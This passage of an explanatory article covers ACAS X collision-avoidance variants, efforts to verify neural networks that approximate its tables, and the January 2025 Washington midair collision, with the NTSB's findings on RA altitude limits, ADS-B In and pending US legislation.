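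The computer optimises the ACAS X table once, from a model that people specified, and the system learns nothing in flight. Popular descriptions of ACAS X as "informed by AI" can therefore mislead.

### Versions for other aircraft

Because changing the aircraft means changing the model and not rewriting the rules, the FAA has supported a family of versions:

| Version | Intended use | Orders |
|---|---|---|
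| Xa | Airliners and other aircraft that now carry TCAS II | Vertical |
| Xo | Xa with a special table for one chosen aircraft, for example on a parallel approach | Vertical |
| Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Vertical, turns, or both |
| sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Vertical, turns, or both |
| Xr | Helicopters and similar aircraft | Vertical, turns, or both |

Another version, Xp, is meant for light aircraft and would only receive ADS-B broadcasts. Many drones and helicopters cannot climb as fast as an RA for an airliner requires, so their versions use gentler vertical orders and add turns. Coordinating turns is harder than coordinating climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second optimised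 table just to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) considers orders to speed up or slow down, which would suit aircraft that can hover. Katz and colleagues conclude from this and a previous study that such orders help little in the last seconds, though they might be useful earlier.

*Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes the flight tests of Xr that NASA completed with two crewed helicopters in October 2023. The Xr logic can treat the ground as another intruder, which matters for aircraft that spend much of their time near it.

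### Replacing the table with neural networks

The turn logic of ACAS Xu describes the state with seven numbers instead of five, and its tables take up several gigabytes. In the 2010s, researchers proposed replacing them with small neural networks, which approximate the tables' entries instead of storing them. The best-known set consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, takes in the other five numbers and returns a cost for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. These dimensions imply that the 45 networks together hold about 600,000 numbers, or some 2.4 megabytes.

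A network that approximates the logic can be wrong in some states, and testing a sample may miss these errors. Formal verification tries to prove that the network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, or to find a counterexample. A typical requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead.

Reluplex, one of the first tools for this, checked ten such properties in 2017. It proved several, but also found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, an error that had also appeared in simulation. Some checks took days and others never finished. These networks became a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

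Recent verification methods provide more than a yes-or-no answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on how often the networks violate a property, which is more informative about risk than a single counterexample. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs that a verification tool produces, making them easier for a separate program to check. With that check, users don't have to trust the tool itself.

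A proof about a network on its own does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. The network issues a new order every second, so later orders may correct a poor one before it does harm, and a series of acceptable orders can still lead to a collision. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that verifying a network together with the vehicle's motion is harder because the errors in approximating the two interact, particularly when the motion is not linear. Researchers have proved that aircraft avoid each other under such networks, but they used simplified open-source versions of the logic.

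### Checking the table itself

Even a network that matched the table perfectly would be only as safe as the table. In 2015, researchers proved under what conditions a vertical order is safe, assuming that the intruder holds its course. They found cases in which the ACAS X logic of the time disagreed with their theorem. The 2021 study that counted the 16 advisories treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre. It proves that under certain conditions the crew always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, but it does not prove that the table will choose that manoeuvre.

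Other researchers search for failures instead of trying to prove that there are none. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trial and error, to find the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision. Designers can then study these cases, but finding none would not guarantee that the system is safe.

Two studies try to avoid the weaknesses of neural networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests. The compression is exact, so the graph gives the same advice as the table everywhere, and a computer can check its properties and find counterexamples directly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines table entries with a neural network. Its program uses the original entries in regions where it has stored them and the network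 everywhere else. The study also sets out how a manufacturer could argue for certification under AS6983, a forthcoming standard for machine learning in aviation.

All of this is still research. The approved logic for airliners uses the table itself, so a flaw in one of these networks does not imply a flaw in ACAS Xa.

### Approved but not in service

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA's technical order for Xa and Xo took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs. But Maggard (2023) reported in an FAA presentation, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, that no manufacturer had applied for approval of an Xa unit. In 2026 the FAA had still not certified a commercial one.

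The new order for Xa is stricter about failures than the orders for TCAS II, which mentioned only the loss of the whole function. It classes a missing or incorrect RA as hazardous, the second most serious level. One reason for the change was a 2006 collision over Brazil, in which one crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off.

Europe has allowed Xa since 10 March 2025, but nobody has yet put it into service there, apparently because it isn't required. US rules require Xa only on entirely new types of aircraft, and existing types can keep TCAS. In June 2026 the manufacturer ACSS therefore expected Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). AIN found no other large avionics maker that would say it was working on ACAS X.

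The uncrewed version, Xu, is likely to fly first, because drones have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. The FAA released its orders for Xu equipment on 2 March 2026, and ACSS plans to certify a unit in 2027. ACSS expects to certify Xr around 2029, though the standard for that version was still unfinished in spring 2026.

Legislation could speed this up. After the collision near Washington, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended requiring ACAS X on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS, including existing ones. According to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*, the House's ALERT Act would have required Xa on more aircraft and Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace, while the Senate's ROTOR Act called only for a plan. Negotiators from both chambers announced a deal in November 2026, but it centres on equipment to receive ADS-B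 broadcasts, and they were still negotiating the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

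## What happens near the ground, where TCAS gives no orders?

Neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa issues RAs below about 1,000 feet. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flew into the path of a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan airport, and the collision killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was too low for either system to have issued its crew an RA to climb. The fullest account is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

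### Why the orders stop

TCAS shuts down in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. Each limit has a tolerance of 100 feet, so RAs stop at 900 feet on the way down and start at 1,100 feet on the way up.

| Height above ground (±100 feet) | What TCAS no longer issues below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | "Increase descent" |
| 1,100 feet | "Descend" |
| 1,000 feet | Any RA |
| 500 feet | The spoken part of a TA |

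Orders to descend stop first because there is little room left below. The limit on all other RAs exists largely because, in early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting to take off set off RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Many transponders now report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could ignore most aircraft on the ground, but nobody has lowered the limits.

A jet on a normal approach at 130 knots descends about 690 feet per minute, so it spends roughly its last 80 seconds below 900 feet. The crew can still get a TA, about 20 seconds before closest approach. Higher up, a TA prepares the crew for an RA, but below 900 feet no RA will follow. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet for American Airlines, told its pilots to look for the traffic after a TA and not to manoeuvre on the TA alone. Investigators asked five PSA pilots below what height RAs stop, and only one knew. The others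 might have taken the absence of an RA as a sign that there was no serious threat.

### Separation by eye

Near an airport, US controllers may replace the usual minimum distances with "visual separation". Either the tower controller watches both aircraft and gives instructions, or a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. Visual separation has no minimum distance, whereas the radar minimum between a helicopter and a jet at Reagan airport was 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

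The controller must tell the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction, type and, unless it is obvious, what its crew intends to do. If the two aircraft are converging, the controller must also warn the other crew. The pilot is responsible for avoiding the other aircraft, but the controller must still issue a safety alert on noticing that aircraft are dangerously close.

A former manager of the Reagan tower said it relied on pilots to separate themselves visually "99% of the time" because of the layout of the helicopter routes. One route, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet, followed the east bank of the Potomac close to the approach path to runway 33. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying below that altitude would keep them clear of airliners.

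An Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he had found it. Otherwise the controller might make him wait, and he expected to see the aircraft within 15 or 20 seconds anyway. He assumed that other pilots did the same. If so, a controller who hears "traffic in sight" cannot be sure that the pilot sees the other aircraft.

### The last two minutes

The jet was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard. To make room for departures, the controller asked its crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, and they agreed. The jet then left the line of arriving aircraft, turning right and then back across the river. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with a crew of three, was on an evaluation flight for a pilot using night vision goggles. Its instructor handled the radio. Helicopters and airliners used different frequencies, so each crew could hear the controller but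 not the other crew.

| Before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter about a jet at 1,200 feet "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" does not reach the helicopter. The instructor reports the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation, and the controller approves. The jet is 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south |
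| 26 s | The tower's conflict alert, the American equivalent of the STCA, goes off |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they have the jet in sight. At about the same time the jet's crew get a TA at 448 feet |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the message |
| 15 s | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. The aircraft are 0.84 nautical miles apart |
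| 6 s | The instructor asks the pilot to move left, away from the middle of the river, and guesses that this is why the controller called |
| 1 s | The jet's crew pull up hard |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet when he reported it in sight. It thinks the missing word reinforced the crew's belief that the jet was no threat, although they did hear "runway three three". The jet was also hard to see. Two aircraft on a collision course hardly move in each other's view, so each crew had to pick out a nearly stationary light against city lights at night.

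The jet's crew said nothing about the TA. They were turning onto their final approach by hand, and the controller had not told them about the helicopter. TCAS sometimes cannot determine another aircraft's bearing and then shows only its distance and altitude. The flight recorder doesn't store whether the crew's TA included a bearing, and PSA's simulators could not reproduce a TA without one. If the TA had come about six seconds later, the jet would have been below 400 feet and the crew would not have heard it.

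### What the controller saw and said

The controller was handling both airliners and helicopters. Under the tower's procedures, these jobs should normally be separate until 21:30 on weekdays, but supervisors had kept them combined since 15:40. The supervisor on duty said there were enough staff to separate the jobs. Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, including five helicopters. He spent 60 per cent of the last two minutes speaking or listening on the radio.

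The controller told investigators that he had meant to warn the jet but expected it to land before the helicopter arrived. When the conflict alert went off, he spoke to the helicopter within six seconds. The alert looks and sounds the same however serious the conflict is. It could be heard in 18 of his transmissions during the previous half hour, and controllers said they often got it for aircraft that were already moving apart.

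The FAA's standard safety alert gives the other aircraft's position, suggests a manoeuvre and ends with "immediately". The controller instead asked a question, then gave an order that the helicopter's crew did not fully hear. His question relied on the crew's judgement, which had already been wrong, and they gave the same answer. The NTSB lists the failure to issue safety alerts among the causes, since a warning might have led either crew to act.

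The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the FAA and the Army. The FAA had placed a helicopter route next to an approach path, had not reviewed it as required, had not acted on warnings, and had relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The Army had not made sure its pilots understood altimeter errors, and the helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that the Army's own investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

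### What an RA could have done

The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on the jet and a reduced altitude limit for RAs. The jet's crew would have received an order to manoeuvre, and the risk of a collision would have fallen by more than 90 per cent. With the existing limits, ACAS Xa would only have given them a TA about eight seconds earlier.

A rough calculation with the ordinary TCAS rules gives a similar result. If the settings for the lowest layer of airspace, a 15-second warning and a DMOD of 0.20 nautical miles, had applied all the way down, the RA would have come about 16 seconds before the collision at a closing speed of 200 knots. The jet was descending at about 8 feet per second, so a standard climb at 25 feet per second would have changed its vertical speed by 33 feet per second. A crew who responded after five seconds would have been about 290 feet above their original path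 by the time of the collision, which is ample. A crew who took ten seconds would have gained only about 120 feet. The NTSB's 90 per cent may be optimistic if its simulated pilots responded promptly, since many crews respond late or weakly at greater heights.

Lower limits would also produce more unnecessary RAs, since TCAS already issues many to aircraft whose pilots are keeping each other in sight. If helicopters routinely pass a few hundred feet below landing jets, RAs would make some of those jets abandon their landings. That would sometimes be right, as it would have been in January 2025, but climbing away from the runway has its own risks.

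An encounter between two Delta Air Lines jets in Atlanta on 27 July 2026 showed one of those risks. Cooper (2026), in *Anti-collision alarms sound in the cockpits of two Delta planes*, describes it from the radio recordings. Flight 1568 was about to land when its pilot, worried that another aircraft would not leave the runway in time, decided to climb away and try again. Flight 2472 had just taken off from a parallel runway, and the controller had told it to turn right and climb to 4,000 feet. The controller then gave flight 1568 the same instruction. RAs sounded in both cockpits almost at once. According to Flightradar24's tracking data, the aircraft passed about 1,800 feet apart horizontally and 600 feet vertically. Each had about 150 passengers and six crew, according to Donastorg (2026), in *2 Delta planes have close call at Atlanta airport*.

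A pilot of flight 2472 reported "responding RA", a nonstandard but clear phrase, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta flights close call at Atlanta airport triggers cockpit alert* reports that the controller told the flight to turn and climb away. If the RA was to descend, the instruction to climb contradicted it, but neither Cooper nor FOX 5 Atlanta gives the direction of the RAs, and the FAA is still investigating. Both jets must have been above the limit for RAs, about 1,000 feet, by then. If they had met a few hundred feet lower, the crews would have received only TAs.

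The Atlanta encounter supports lower limits but also shows their drawback. Any RA to a landing aircraft would make it climb, as flight 1568 did, into airspace that departing aircraft use. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits first and to require them only if they prove safe. It also wants helicopters in the busiest airspace to carry ACAS Xr. In a simulation of the Washington collision, equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near collision by more than half without any change to the jet's TCAS, according to the NTSB's board meeting slides (2026).

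### Showing pilots the traffic

The other main remedy is ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and shows them to the pilots. Since 2020 the FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to make these broadcasts, called ADS-B Out. Unlike a TCAS display, ADS-B In can show which way each aircraft is heading, and some versions speak the position aloud, for example "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". The TCAS alert is only "Traffic, traffic", so the pilots must look down at the display before they know where to look outside.

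The NTSB found that it made no difference that the helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, though much of the public argument has been about this. The jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast, and the controller already had the helicopter on radar. If the jet had been equipped with ADS-B In, ground stations could have sent it the helicopter's position from the radar data.

UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that, in the NTSB's modelling, ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds. The TA they received came at 20 seconds. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has said that ADS-B would have prevented the collision (Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères*). She is probably right, but the modelling shows only when a warning would have sounded. The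 crew would still have had to find the helicopter in the dark and decide what to do without an order.

The helicopter's crew already had something close to ADS-B In. They carried tablets with a traffic display, and at least one tablet was connected to a portable receiver. That setup could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets while flying low along the river, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. This is good evidence that a traffic display does little unless the crew can hear its alerts.

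A traffic display also moves work from the controller to the pilots, because pilots who can see where nearby aircraft are going start to judge for themselves whether a conflict is developing. The FAA says pilots must not use the display to separate themselves or to leave a clearance. Under visual separation, though, the pilots are already responsible for avoiding the other aircraft, and the display helps them check that they are watching the right light. The case for ADS-B In is strongest here, because the helicopter's crew seem to have been watching the wrong one.

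It is less certain how controllers would respond to better-informed pilots. American Airlines has fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 Airbus A321s and says it made arrivals more efficient in two trials of two years each. But the Reagan tower also relied so heavily on visual separation for the sake of efficiency. If controllers hand over separation more often because pilots have displays, some of the safety benefit will disappear. Neither the airline's trials nor the NTSB's simulations tested this. Pritchett and Hansman's experiments suggest another problem, since people judging traffic from a display often want to act at a different time from the system's alert. A pilot who turns early because of a display could surprise a controller who is already solving the same conflict.

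### Where the law stands

For now, the FAA is moving work back to controllers, who may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of helicopter route beside Reagan airport and restricted the use of two runways, including runway 33, while certain helicopters are nearby. It suspended Army training flights there in May 2025, after a Black Hawk came too close to the airport and two airliners had to abandon their landings (CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*).

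Congress had not passed a law by early December 2026. The Senate's ROTOR Act would require aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to also have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. It fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed for fast-track passage in the House, and the House passed its own bill. Under an agreement the two chambers reached in November, the requirement would apply to airliners, business jets and private aircraft, but the military's part is still undecided. Senator Ted Cruz hopes to pass the agreement before the new Congress meets in January.

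The type of equipment matters because of what happened to the helicopter's tablets. The ROTOR Act would let private aircraft below 12,500 pounds use cheaper equipment, including portable receivers. Walsh reports that the airline pilots' union wants displays built into the cockpit. The jet was a CRJ700, a type with no approved ADS-B In product at the time of the accident, so airlines flying it would first need a manufacturer to develop one.

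The House's ALERT Act asks the FAA only to study the "feasibility" of lower altitude limits for RAs in ACAS Xa. A committee would then consider the results. The NTSB says this does not fully carry out its recommendation.

The Army had planned to resume its training flights near Reagan airport in December, but it told lawmakers on 30 November that it would wait (Shepardson 2026, *Army agrees to delay resumption of Washington-area helicopter flights*). The Army now hopes to start in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The FAA must approve the flights first, and on 1 December it had not received a formal request.
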